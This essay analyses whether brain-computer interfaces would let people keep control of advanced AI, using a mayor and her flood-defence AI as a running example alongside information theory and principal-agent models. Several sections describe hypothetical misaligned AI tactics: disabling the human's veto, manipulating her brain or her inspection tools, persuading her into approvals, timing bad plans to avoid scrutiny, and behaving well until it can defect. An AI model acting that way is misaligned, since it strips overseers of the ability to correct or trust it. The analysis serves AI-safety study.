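Yampolskiy has not become more hopeful. In a conversation with Fridman, reported in Benzinga's *Elon Musk's Neuralink 'Incredible Technology' Can Make Humans 'Superhuman,' Says AI Expert*, he praised the technology's uses but warned of a "biological bottleneck". In an interview with The Great Simplification (2026), he said that nobody could control a general superintelligence and called for a permanent ban on building one. His doubts about linked systems are part of this more general view.

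Yampolskiy also defines control rather strictly. In *On Controllability of AI* he argues that if humans give the orders, some of the orders will be dangerous, and if a superintelligence makes the decisions, humans are not in charge even if it treats them well. He says that losing control in this sense need not be a catastrophe. A defender of linked systems could accept that the mayor would lose this kind of control over the flood defences and still hope that she would get the city she wanted.

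### When the human starts to hold the system back

In the Grok test at a Neuralink participant's home, the implant's user is smarter than the agent in many ways, so improving the agent would improve the pair. According to niplav, this is the usual situation while an AI is below human level. Once the AI is better than the human in most of the fields a task requires, the human limits the pair's performance. This change would come at different times for different tasks. For example, the mayor's AI might overtake her in hydrology years before it could match her sense of what the council will accept.

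One cause of the bottleneck is that the AI thinks faster. Another is that its concepts may become increasingly alien, so that it has to translate them before a human can use them. Its model of the river might depend on ten thousand quantities that no language has names for, and the mayor would receive a summary such as "the old town floods about once a century". Even an infinitely fast link would not remove this difficulty, because the summary is short so that she can understand it, and a longer one would help only if she could follow it.

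The mayor might well not notice when she became the bottleneck. niplav notes that such a pair would probably still do better than the human alone, and she would see the results keep improving. To see that she was holding the AI back, she would have to compare the pair with the same AI running without her.

niplav claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment, and the essay offers arguments, not measurements. It also calls Musk's comparison with the limbic system "leaky", on the grounds that the limbic system is not a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex with different goals. This seems to have the comparison upside down, since Musk compares the human, not the AI, to the limbic system.

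Musk's argument requires the human to stay in control, but higher bandwidth alone would not ensure that. *Cognition spaces* (2026), a paper that classifies natural, artificial and mixed minds, treats control as separate from how closely the human and the AI are connected. In some tightly joined hybrids the human can still monitor, interpret and constrain what the whole system does, while in others with an equally tight connection the human's control has weakened.

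### Why a misaligned AI might neutralise its human

Yampolskiy does not separate two ways a human might lose her place, which have different causes. In one, the AI is misaligned and the human is an obstacle to its goal. niplav calls removing her a convergent instrumental strategy, meaning a step that helps with almost any goal. Suppose the mayor's AI aims for the smallest possible repair bill over the next century, and the cheapest plan is to clear half the old town. The mayor would object if she understood the plan, and she can override it. Her power to do so makes the smallest bill less likely, so an AI that pursued that goal hard enough would have a reason to take that power away.

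A misaligned AI would probably do better to keep the mayor in office and make sure she agreed than to disconnect her, because the city's bank honours her signature. With write access, it could act on her brain directly. niplav points out that people have had long practice in resisting manipulative talk, because their ancestors lived among manipulative talkers, but nothing has prepared the brain for hostile signals sent straight to its neurons. Removing write access would prevent this, but not every other form of manipulation. An AI that knew which tools she used to inspect it might alter its own workings so that the tools displayed something misleading.

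The strength of this reason depends on what kind of agent the AI is. niplav assumes a maximiser, an agent that always prefers more of what it aims at, because nobody has a satisfactory mathematical description of the alternatives. An AI that settled for a good enough repair bill would have less to gain by silencing the mayor. It would still have something to gain, though, because she might prevent even a good enough bill.

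The best reply is that an AI's goals could give it a reason to keep her. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed such an AI. Preposterous Universe's *Stuart Russell on Making Artificial Intelligence Compatible with Humans* summarises his proposal as programming machines to work out human goals by observing what humans do, instead of building fixed goals into them. Such a machine starts out uncertain about what people want, which makes a human's veto useful to it. Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed the idea mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017).

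Say the mayor's AI has a plan to dredge the harbour. Its evidence suggests a 70% chance that she would like the result, worth +10, and a 30% chance that she would hate it, worth −10. Cancelling the plan is worth 0. If the AI goes ahead without asking, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4.

If it asks, and she cancels the plan whenever she would hate it, the expected value is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.

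An AI that wanted a good result by her standards would ask her, and disabling her veto would cost it three points.

As the AI learns what she wants, it has less reason to ask her. At 99% confidence, going ahead is worth 9.8 and asking is worth 9.9, so the AI does better by not asking if the delay reduces the value by more than 0.1. A faster link, which is supposed to tell the AI more about what she wants, would bring it to that confidence sooner. She loses only the chance to be asked if the AI's estimate of her is right, but if it is confidently wrong, it will ignore her for the same reason. The example also assumes that she can recognise a plan she would hate, which may be optimistic if the harm is a harbour that will take twenty years to silt up.

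Russell's approach therefore answers the argument for neutralising the human only if developers have already managed to train the AI in this way, and only while the AI remains suitably unsure. niplav similarly concludes that merging helps only if the AI is already aligned or is not a maximiser.

### Why an aligned pair might lose to rivals

Even if the AI is perfectly aligned and nobody tricks the mayor, competition could give her a sensible reason to stop making decisions herself. Suppose a second port, further down the coast, lets its AI run the flood defences alone, and both cities want the same dredging ships. The mayor's AI finds a good price and waits while she thinks it over at lunch. By the time she agrees, the other city has booked the ships. After this happens a few times, she may tell her AI to stop asking.

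People who promote implants already argue that workers will need them to compete. caltrek (2026), in *BCIs & Neurotechnology News and Discussions*, reposted a Politico report on a TED talk by the technologist D. Scott Phoenix, who told his audience that a colleague would get a brain chip first and that they would eventually get one too. "The advantages of integration will be hard to compete with," he said. He may be right about an office where everyone else is human, but an employer who prefers linked workers because they are faster will prefer an AI working alone once that is faster still.

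*AI as IA* (2025), a survey of ways to use AI to enhance human intellect, predicts instead that the case for fusing with machines will grow stronger as people become obsolete at work, and perhaps even in moral deliberation. The fear of being left out gives a person a reason to want to merge with a machine, but it doesn't give anyone else a reason to keep her linked to it.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe what this might do to a whole society. People influence institutions openly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because institutions have needed them. A state that depends on its citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars cannot neglect them entirely, and a firm needs people to make its products. If AI does this work, institutions lose that reason to look after people, and voting may give people less influence too. Kulveit and colleagues call this process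 gradual disempowerment. It does not require any AI to rebel. The researchers expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose out to firms that do not. They also cite Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who in 2023 described institutions gradually handing over control under competitive pressure.

Musk hopes that billions of human-AI pairs would decide the future together, but an implant would connect people to the AI doing the work without making them necessary to it. Their share of power would then depend on votes, property and custom. These are real protections, but an implant does nothing to strengthen them.

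Governments could try to protect the human's place by law. A statute might bar cities from building a flood barrier unless a human has chosen the plan, so the mayor would no longer need to worry about a rival that skipped this step. Kulveit and colleagues consider mandatory oversight worthwhile but mostly a stopgap, and think it would need international coordination. Without that coordination, a country that dropped the requirement could gain an advantage over those that kept it.

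The pressure may also be weaker than they suppose. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment, theirs included, for assuming that AI will progress without interruption. If progress stalled while human judgement was still useful, competition would favour keeping the human. Even if AI were far better than humans, delay would matter much more in some activities than in others. In automated trading, a one-second pause can lose the deal. If a flood barrier takes ten years to build and the mayor spends a week choosing the plan, she adds only about 0.2% to the schedule.

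Keeping the human involved adds little delay because she does so little. If she also wanted to examine the discarded plans or the rainfall records behind them, the work would take years instead of a week, and the city down the coast would have its barrier first. A law that requires only her signature would therefore be easier to defend against competitive pressure than one that gave her time to understand what she was signing.

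## How much of the thinking a linked human could do

Signing a plan takes the mayor very little thought. If she wanted to do more of the planning herself, the speed of her brain would limit her, however fast the link was. Two biologists at the California Institute of Technology have tried to measure that speed.

### Ten bits per second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour conveys about 10 bits per second, almost regardless of the task. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In an interview with The Transmitter, *Explaining 'the largest unexplained number in brain science'*, Meister describes the rate as the number of such yes-or-no decisions a person can make in a second.

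Their simplest example is a typist copying a manuscript. A very good one types 120 words a minute, which is two words a second, and an English word has about five characters. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each character might seem to carry 5 bits or more. But English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, and the true figure is only about 1 bit. The typist therefore conveys

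2 words × 5 characters × 1 bit = 10 bits per second.

The fingers may be the slow part, so Zheng and Meister looked for feats that barely involve them. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and solves it. One record holder studied his cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has roughly 2⁶⁵ possible arrangements, so he took in about 65 bits, at 11.8 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in under 13 seconds took in about 18 bits per second. Across all the activities they list, the rates range from about 5 bits per second for memorising strings of ones and zeros to between 30 and 50 for recognising objects at a glance.

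The colour-sensitive cells of a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, but the brain uses only roughly one bit in every hundred million it receives. Zheng and Meister have no explanation for this.

Most people feel that their inner life is much richer than what they can say aloud. Zheng and Meister think this is because a person could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, and feels as though she could have them all. They call this feeling "the Musk illusion". They predict that Musk would communicate with his computer through a Neuralink implant at about 10 bits per second, and that he could get the same result with a telephone.

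### What the estimate leaves out

The estimated speed of human thought depends on what one counts. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison Between Animal Communications and Human Spoken Language* (2025) collects figures that put speech at about 39 bits per second if one counts sounds but only about 13 if one counts words. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told Zimmer (2024), who covered the estimate for the New York Times, that it omits the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a "vastly higher bit rate". He found the argument "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks, though, and planning a city's flood defences is one. Even at 50 bits per second, the mayor would still be very slow compared with her AI.

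A more serious gap is that all the measurements come from people using ordinary bodies. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that they cannot rule out a faster stream of plans or meanings inside the brain, which an implant might tap. Whether such a stream exists is still an open empirical question. Jiang doubts that it could be orders of magnitude faster, because brains evolved to control bodies and work at their pace. A skilled cube solver makes only a few choices a second about which face to turn, and the fingers, spinal cord and sense of touch handle the rest. On this view, the slow part is deciding what to do next, and extra electrodes don't speed that up. Jiang expects better interfaces to bring large gains at first, by bypassing damaged nerves and reducing errors, and much smaller gains after that.

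The estimate also covers only how fast the mayor can express her decisions, and is little guide to how much thought goes into each. A chess player who ponders for five minutes and then picks one of 32 legal moves conveys 5 bits, or about one bit a minute, however hard she thought. But Zheng and Meister have separate evidence that people pursue one line of thought at a time. Even grandmasters consider candidate moves one after another. The mayor would have to go through her eight plans in the same way, while the AI could simulate thousands at once.

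Better implants could still be useful. Matt Angle is not neutral, because his company, Paradromics, makes them, but his point in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* is sound. An implant may have to record a great deal of brain activity to recover one small decision, just as a speed camera needs a sharp picture to read the few characters on a number plate. The implant might also pick up things the mayor never decided to express. Jiang mentions emotions that a person has not yet reported and words that she considered and rejected. An AI could therefore learn about the mayor at more than 10 bits per second, but she would not have chosen or confirmed much of what it learned.

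### Why more input would not speed up thinking

A fast link would also carry information into the mayor's brain. Nick Bostrom argued in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence* (2014) that this would help her less than one might hope. The human retina already sends the brain nearly 10 million bits per second, and a large region of cortex specialises in interpreting them. If the brain cannot think any faster with the data it gets now, sending more will not help unless somebody also upgrades the parts that interpret it, which make up most of the brain. Upgrading all of them would amount to building an artificial general intelligence, and Bostrom saw no reason to put one in a person's head once people could build it.

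He also objected on practical grounds that brain surgery is risky and that a healthy person can get most of the benefits of a connected computer by looking at a screen. According to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the book, he doubted that anyone could download thoughts from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. An AI that tried to write its model of the river into the mayor's memory would face the same difficulty, because it would first have to learn how her brain represents rivers.

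The neurologist Mijail Serruya makes a similar case in *Bandwidth Is Not the Bottleneck*, concluding that a bonobo with a perfect Neuralink "remains a bonobo". Bonobos and humans have much the same eyes, ears and hands, and so roughly the same bandwidth. Humans can design flood barriers because of how their brains are built, including a more elaborate prefrontal cortex and circuits for language.

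This argument is persuasive about the bonobo, but the proposal is to connect the implant to another thinker. If a bonobo had a perfect link to a human engineer, the pair could build a bridge. The pair would be much more capable than the bonobo alone, but the engineer would clearly have designed the bridge.

### How the slow part limits the pair

In 1967 the computer engineer Gene Amdahl pointed out that speeding up one part of a job helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time. Engineers use his law to work out how much they gain by adding processors to a computer. It applies equally well to a human and an AI who share a job. If *h* is the share of the original work left to the human, and the AI does the rest *s* times faster than she would, then

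speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*).

Suppose planning the flood defences would take the mayor 10,000 hours on her own, or about five years of full-time work. If she does 1% of the work and the AI does the rest at 10,000 times her speed, her part takes 100 hours and the AI's takes 59 minutes.

| Who does the planning | Hours needed | Speed compared with the mayor alone |
|---|---|---|
| The mayor alone | 10,000 | 1 |
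| The pair | 101 | 99 |
| The pair, with the mayor working twice as fast | 51 | 196 |
| The AI alone | 1 | 10,000 |

The mayor does 1% of the work but takes 100 of the 101 hours. Even an infinitely fast AI would save only one hour, whereas doubling the mayor's speed would nearly double the speed of the pair. This is a point in Musk's favour, because it makes the human the part most worth improving.

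But a faster link would speed up only part of her work. *Leverage Laws* (2026) gives a formula in which the time an exchange takes depends on how fast the human can produce and absorb information, and it puts the ceiling for speech near 20 bits per second. If the mayor spent 20 of her 100 hours talking and reading and the other 80 thinking, an instantaneous link would save the 20 hours. The pair would then need 81 hours and would be about 123 times as fast as the mayor alone. The AI by itself would still be about 80 times faster than the pair.

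The mayor could also give up more of the work. If she kept one hour of it instead of a hundred, the pair would finish in about two hours. So the pair can come close to the AI's speed only if she does one ten-thousandth of the work, as the objector predicted.

The 1% and the 10,000 are made-up numbers, and nobody knows what the real ones would be. The law also gives an hour that the mayor spends deciding whether the old town should survive the same weight as an hour of checking the gradient of a drain.

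### Three bits

Choosing between eight plans takes at most three yes-or-no answers. The first could rule out four of the plans, the second two more, and the third would settle it. In the language of information theory, the mayor's choice supplies

log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Her choice supplies less information if the AI can predict it. If the AI is 90% sure that she will pick the tidal barrier, and considers the other seven plans equally likely, her choice supplies only about three quarters of a bit on average. Either way, the link makes no difference, because she takes a week to choose and could convey her choice in under a third of a second at 10 bits per second.

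If a million of the AI's intermediate decisions were evenly balanced yes-or-no questions, they would total a million bits. An objector might be tempted to conclude that the mayor determined three millionths of the result.

That would be a mistake, because bits measure how many alternatives a choice rules out, not how much those alternatives matter. Picking one of 256 colours for the floodgates takes 8 bits, while deciding whether to evacuate the city takes one. Angle gives the example of Hamlet, who spends a soliloquy on a choice between two options.

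Three bits could therefore settle everything that matters to the mayor, or nothing. Suppose all eight plans clear half the old town to keep the repair bill down. Her choice decides where the pumps go, so it supplies 3 bits about the plan but none about whether the old town survives. If just one of the eight plans had spared the old town, she could have saved it by choosing that plan, provided she could tell which one it was. The number of plans she sees therefore matters less than whether they differ in the ways she cares about, which depends on the AI because it drew up the list.

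She can also tell the AI what she wants before it draws up any plans. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves a lower limit on how much a designer has to say in order to give an AI an objective. Let *r*\* be the objective the designer really has, and *r̂* the one the AI ends up with. A message of fixed length *k* bits must satisfy

*k* ≥ *I*(*r*\*; *r̂*),

where *I* is the mutual information, meaning how much one of the two reveals about the other. It follows that a 3-bit choice, taken by itself, can tell the AI at most 3 bits about the mayor's wishes.

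However, even a slow talker can say a lot over a few days. At 10 bits per second, a million bits takes about 28 hours. Nobody knows how many bits it would take to describe a city that the mayor would be happy with, and an AI that already understood people well would need fewer from her. The limit is also only a minimum, because a long enough message can still be badly chosen. Still, the amount a human can say in a few days weakens Musk's claim that she must have a fast channel to make her will known. It also weakens the objector's argument, if the objector thinks that a slow human could not set the goal.

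### Controlling a system by setting its goal

Two results from the theory of control seem at first to rule out the mayor's position altogether. The older is the law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby published in 1956. By variety he meant the number of different states something can be in. Say that eight kinds of storm threaten the harbour and that, with the floodgate in any given position, each kind produces a different water level. If the gate has only two positions, no operator can reduce the number of possible levels below four. To get the same safe level every time, she would need eight positions. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) gives the general form,

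*V*(*E*′) ≥ *V*(*E*) − *V*(*R*),

where *V*(*E*) is the variety of the environment, *V*(*R*) that of the regulator and *V*(*E*′) what remains after regulation, all of them as logarithms. In the harbour, 3 bits of storm minus 1 bit of gate leaves at least 2 bits of water level.

Ashby's law concerns only the differences that would change the result the regulator is trying to hold steady. People often state it much more strongly. According to *Complexity Control* (2024), anything that governs a larger complex system must be of comparable complexity, which would mean the mayor could not govern a superintelligence. But a cheap thermostat can keep a room warm even though the air has an astronomical number of possible arrangements, because hardly any of them affect the temperature. The heating fails when it can't produce enough heat for a blizzard, an example from *Reframing AI Loss of Control*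 (2026). The person who set the dial to 20 degrees doesn't need to know anything about air or blizzards in either case.

When the mayor only sets a goal, she is like the person at the dial. The AI does the regulating and has plenty of variety, so Ashby's law gives no reason to think this arrangement must fail.

This becomes a problem for the mayor if the AI itself might go wrong and she has to correct it. She is then the regulator, and the AI's possible errors take the place of the storms. *A Bifurcation-Theoretic Framework for the Controllability of Emergent Intelligent Systems* (2026) argues that an overseer must be able to tell apart the kinds of behaviour the system actually shows. It classes an apparent counterexample, in which a weak AI model supervises the training of a stronger one and still draws out its abilities, as "teaching" rather than "guarding". A teacher needs very little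 information to point an able pupil in the right direction, whereas a guard has to notice each kind of misconduct. The mayor could perhaps manage the teaching. A veto would make guarding easier, since the same "no" deals with every bad plan, but she would still have to recognise which plans were bad.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* also holds that Ashby's law applies to what a system will do rather than what it can do. A mayor's power to reject all eight plans doesn't count under the law if the mayor would never do so.

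The second result comes from the physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd. It concerns entropy, which here means uncertainty about what state a system is in. A controller can reduce this uncertainty without looking at the system, as a floodgate does if it closes every night at ten. Engineers call this open-loop control. In closed-loop control, the controller measures the system first and acts on what it learns. Touchette and Lloyd proved in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* that

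Δ*H*_closed ≤ Δ*H*_open + *I*(*X*; *C*).

The left side is the reduction in entropy that closed-loop control achieves. Δ*H*_open is the most that open-loop control could achieve, and *I*(*X*; *C*) is the information that the controller *C* has about the system's state *X*. This means that one bit of measurement improves control by at most one bit, as their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, explains.

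For example, the river might be equally likely to be at any of 16 levels, which is 4 bits of uncertainty. If closing the gate on a timetable can remove at most 1 bit, and a gauge that reports only "high" or "low" supplies 1 more, then at least 2 bits remain, which is four equally likely levels. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) states the limit for a single control action, so a controller that keeps measuring can keep improving. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) reports that later researchers extended the analysis from entropy to other cost functions.

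Controlling the flood defences depends on the information the AI gets from its river gauges, not on the mayor's 10 bits per second. Her rate matters if she tries to steer the AI by watching it. In an hour she could take in about 36,000 bits about what it was doing, while it made millions of decisions. Most of her control would then have to come from the open-loop term, which loosely corresponds to whatever people did before she started watching, most importantly how the AI's developers trained it.

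Touchette and Lloyd's limit is also about uncertainty, not about whether people get what they want. If an AI were certain to demolish the old town, there would be very little uncertainty about the town's future, even if the linked human wanted to keep it.

### Enlarging the human instead

All these calculations assume that the mayor's brain stays the same. Some advocates of brain interfaces hope to increase the brain's general computing power, or to expand working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is thinking about at the moment. A mayor with a much larger working memory might compare all eight plans at once. That would cut her 80 hours of thinking as well as her 20 hours of talking.

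The figure of 10 bits per second describes brains as they are now, so it doesn't prove that exceeding that rate is impossible. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador said in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" the limit, but he added that nobody really knows why it exists. It is hard to be confident either way without knowing the cause.

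Advocates of such an interface admit that it would be very hard to build. They think it would need a few hundred million connections, roughly as many as the nerve fibres that join the two halves of the brain. Today's medical implants have a few thousand at most. That is enough for their present uses, and their makers have little reason to add more, since more connections would damage more tissue, raise costs and make regulatory approval harder.

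The next obstacles are moving data and removing heat. Neuralink's implant sends its signals by low-power Bluetooth, which is far too slow to carry the output of a hundred million connections. The advocates expect to need optical fibres running in both directions, an external power supply, and probably a pump that circulates coolant between the skull and a radiator. They doubt that the FDA would approve a permanent bundle of cables and pipes coming out of a patient's head. Merge Labs hopes to avoid these problems by using molecules and ultrasound. But molecules spread slowly and in every direction, and ultrasound distorts as it passes from one material to another, so it is unclear how either could pick out individual neurons at the right moment.

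Even if it worked, somebody would have to decide what to connect. If the added circuits were an AI that had learned its goals elsewhere, the mayor would have a bigger mind, but the AI would still do most of the thinking in it. Serruya's alternative is a second substrate, built from the kinds of circuit that evolution has already tested, which would develop alongside the person's own brain. This resembles the AI that grows up with its human, and it would take just as long.

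Time may be the worst problem. Musk wanted brain interfaces to be working before superintelligence got far along. But one advocate guesses that Merge Labs' technology is at least ten years away with a lot of help from AI, and thirty without it. On the ten-year schedule, AI would already be doing much of the neuroscience.

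## What a human's approval is worth when the AI does the planning

If implants leave the mayor's brain about as slow as it is now, she will influence the flood defences mostly by accepting or rejecting what the AI proposes. In the example so far, she does this once, at the end, when the AI offers her eight plans. Vitalik Buterin's proposal would involve her much earlier and more often, and it is probably the best anyone has made for keeping the human in charge of a linked system.

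### Feedback at each step

Buterin set it out in *My techno-optimism*, an essay of late 2023 that he discussed the next year on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He starts with AI image generators, most of which at the time took a written request and returned a finished picture, so the person had one chance to influence the result. Buterin preferred tools in which the artist and the AI pass a draft back and forth. He also liked the Open Agency Architecture, a design that splits an AI's work into separate components, such as interpreting information, making plans and carrying them out, with feedback from various people between them. Brain-computer interfaces would take this further by cutting the time for each exchange from seconds to milliseconds and reducing the mental effort of asking the AI for something.

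He makes the fairly modest claim that human feedback at each step would "reduce the incentive to offload high-level planning responsibility to the AI itself", and so make the AI less likely to do something badly at odds with human values. The point about incentives is a good one, because people often hand over a whole project when checking each part is a nuisance. If the mayor could easily answer a question about the marsh, she would have less reason to tell the AI to sort it out by itself.

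Buterin still holds this view. *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025) describes three stages. People would build AI as a tool for now, then use brain interfaces and similar devices to tighten the feedback between human and machine, and reach superintelligence only as a close combination of the two. According to MyToken's *Vitalik Buterin Criticizes Agentic AI, Calls for Editable Models and Neurotech Integration*, he would also like an interface that senses a person's emotional responses while the AI is generating its output. Such feedback would bring back the danger that the AI learns to pursue the mayor's relief instead of the city's safety.

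"Each step" cannot mean every decision. If the AI makes a million intermediate decisions and the mayor spends a minute on each, she needs about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. Somebody has to choose which decisions reach her. If the AI chooses, it keeps an important part of the high-level planning. Engineers could instead fix the checkpoints in advance, so that she always reviews the forecast, the list of aims and the shortlist. But an important decision might fall between two checkpoints. For example, the choice of rainfall records sounds like a technical detail, but it might determine whether the old town looks worth saving.

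Buterin raises a more serious objection in the same essay. He doubts that humans could go on giving orders to superintelligent machines, as the crew does in *Star Trek*, because the humans would be less intelligent and less well informed than the machines. He asks the reader to imagine being the legal slave of an eight-year-old child, and suspects that most people could talk the child into signing a paper that set them free. For Buterin this is a reason to merge with AI instead of commanding it. But a mayor who gives feedback through an implant still has to approve plans that the AI understands better than she does. Unless the link makes her much more intelligent, the AI could talk her into approving what it wants, and the implant would only let her approve it faster.

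Buterin expects people to become smarter eventually, by changing their biology and perhaps by uploading their minds to computers. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, said in his introduction that he suspected merging with AI was a "vain hope".

A human's approval of an AI's plan would be worth more if the human understood the plan, and also if the AI wanted what was good for the human. Economists have a model of how these two factors combine.

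### The right to decide and control over the decision

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to make a decision, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Real authority tends to go to whoever has the relevant knowledge. Shareholders have formal authority over a company's board, but the board may follow the top executives, who often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions suggest.

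The model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who looks for projects on her behalf. Here they are the mayor and her AI. Before anyone investigates, all the projects look alike, and some are bad enough that neither party would pick one at random. The principal learns how good the projects are with probability *E*, and the agent with probability *e*. There are then three possibilities:

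- If the principal learns enough to choose, she picks the project that is best for her.
- If she does not but the agent does, he proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because she has nothing better to go on.
- If neither of them learns anything, they do nothing.

How well she does in the second case depends on congruence, written α. In general, α is the share of her best possible payoff that she can expect from the agent's favourite project. In a simple version of the model, where each party has one good project, it is also the probability that the agent's favourite is good for her. Leaving out the cost of investigating, her expected payoff as a share of the maximum is

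*E* + (1 − *E*)*e*α.

Suppose the mayor can properly judge one set of plans in a thousand, so *E* = 0.001, while the AI nearly always knows what it is doing, so *e* = 0.99. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has measured them for a linked system. If α = 0.1, her expected payoff is

0.001 + 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 0.10.

With α = 0.9, it is about 0.89. A link that made her ten times as likely to understand the plans would hardly change either figure.

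| Chance that the mayor can judge the plans | Payoff when α = 0.1 | Payoff when α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

To do as well with the badly matched AI as with the well-matched one, she would have to understand about 88% of the plans it gave her, and a person who could do that would have little need for a superintelligence.

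Understanding still helps. When α is low, raising *E* by one percentage point helps the mayor almost as much as raising α by one percentage point. But her *E* starts so low that even a tenfold improvement adds less than one point. If she could follow a third of the AI's plans, *E* would be one third, and the formula would give a much more optimistic result.

The model also puts a value on the veto itself. Suppose the city gave the AI the right to decide. It would carry out its own favourite plan whenever it had one, and would take the mayor's suggestion otherwise. Her expected payoff would be *e*α + (1 − *e*)*E*. Subtracting this from the first formula gives the value of her right to decide:

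*eE*(1 − α).

The right to decide therefore matters only when the human and the AI both understand the plans and want different ones. With the bad AI, it is worth about 0.09% of the maximum over the slow link and about 0.9% over the faster one.

That calculation holds *E* and *e* fixed, but Aghion and Tirole let both parties choose how hard to investigate. An employee who expects his boss to overrule him puts less effort into finding good projects, which is one of Aghion and Tirole's main reasons for giving subordinates the right to decide. That reason probably doesn't apply to an AI, which could keep searching however often the mayor rejected its proposals. So although her veto may be worth little, she would gain almost nothing by giving it up.

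### Why she might stop checking

Trust reduces the mayor's reason to investigate. In the model, learning enough to choose for herself gains her 1 − *e*α, which is 0.90 with the badly matched AI and 0.11 with the well-matched one. A mayor who trusts her AI to be well matched therefore has roughly an eighth as much reason to look closely. Checking less is sensible if she is right about α. If she believes it is 0.9 when it is really 0.1, she will check just as little and end up with about a tenth of what she could have had. She will also have approved every plan, so anyone reading the record will see perfect agreement between her and the AI.

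Buterin's proposal relies on the AI to explain each step well enough for the human's feedback to be meaningful. Aghion and Tirole examine when an agent would volunteer information that makes his superior's investigation easier. If she learns enough to choose her favourite project, he can expect a share β of his own best payoff. If she doesn't, he gets that best payoff whenever he has found a project he likes, which happens with probability *e*. He therefore gains by helping her only if β > *e*.

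With *e* = 0.99, an AI that behaved like this agent would help the mayor understand only if her favourite plan gave it more than 99% of what it could get from its own. Even a small difference in goals would stop it from helping. The comparison has limits. Aghion and Tirole had ambitious employees in mind, and developers may be able to train an AI to explain itself whatever the consequences. But if they fail, *E* and α will tend to be low together, so the mayor will understand least when she has most reason to check the AI's plan.

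Approval is worth even less when it is given in a hurry. Aghion and Tirole show that a superior investigates less when a decision is more urgent, and that if she trusts the agent enough she may approve his project without looking at it. They add that an agent whose project doesn't suit her might have a reason to submit it late. If a revised plan for the floodgates arrives the evening before a storm, the mayor won't have time to read it with the special care it needs.

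### When a bad plan does harm

Like Aghion and Tirole's basic model, the formula assumes that blindly approving the agent's preferred plan never leaves the principal worse off than doing nothing. That assumption can fail for flood defences, because a badly placed barrier can push water into streets that used to stay dry.

A small extension, which is not in their paper, allows for this. Say that a good plan gains the mayor *B* and a bad one costs her *L*. If she approves without understanding, she can expect

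α*B* − (1 − α)*L*,

which is positive only if

α > *L* / (*B* + *L*).

If the possible loss equals the possible gain, she needs an AI whose plans suit her more than half the time. If the loss is nine times the gain, α has to exceed 0.9, and if it is 99 times the gain, α has to exceed 0.99. A congruence of 0.9 does not justify blind approval when a mistake could flood the city, even though it looked excellent in the table. However, the inequality assigns no loss to doing nothing. If the city will flood without a barrier, she can reasonably accept a lower α.

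The possibility of harm also gives the principal's veto a new use. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a principal who doesn't understand the projects but knows that one of them would hurt her. She can refuse to approve anything until the agent proves that his proposal isn't the harmful one. This works only if his proof is what they call hard information, which she can verify immediately and without effort or expense, rather than soft information, which she would have to take on trust.

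The mayor could adopt the same rule and refuse to sign without evidence. A map showing which streets the builders will clear is fairly hard information, because she can check whether the old town is on it. A forecast that the barrier will hold for a century is soft, because she can't confirm it without waiting a century. The rule would protect her against the cruder harms, but she would depend on α for protection against the rest, and her veto does not raise α.

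### How people govern experts they cannot check

A defender of linked systems may object that people already approve things they can't fully evaluate. Patients can't judge a surgeon's technique, company directors approve accounts they could not have prepared, and voters choose governments without understanding monetary policy. *E* is low in all these cases, yet nobody concludes that surgeons have seized power over their patients. The arrangement works tolerably well because α is high, and societies have worked hard to keep it high. Aghion and Tirole suggest that organisations can do this by choosing and training people carefully, designing careers, and limiting what subordinates are allowed to do. People outside an organisation, such as patients, rely more on track records, second opinions and liability.

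Judging by track record works fairly well for an AI, and in one respect better than for a human, because an AI can build up a longer record. A surgeon may perform a few hundred operations a year, but copies of one AI could plan flood defences for thousands of towns. If it had produced 300 plans without a bad one, and the next plan were of the same kind, the mayor could be about 95% confident that fewer than one plan in a hundred was bad. This would just about satisfy the inequality when the loss is 99 times the gain.

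However, a barrier's quality only shows in a great storm, which may come forty years after the AI designed it. By then the developer will have replaced the AI many times, and the record will belong to a system that nobody uses. A misaligned AI might also work honestly on routine jobs, and keep a spotless record, until a job gave it a chance to pursue its own goals. A surgeon could in principle do the same, but would have very little to gain from doing a hip replacement dishonestly.

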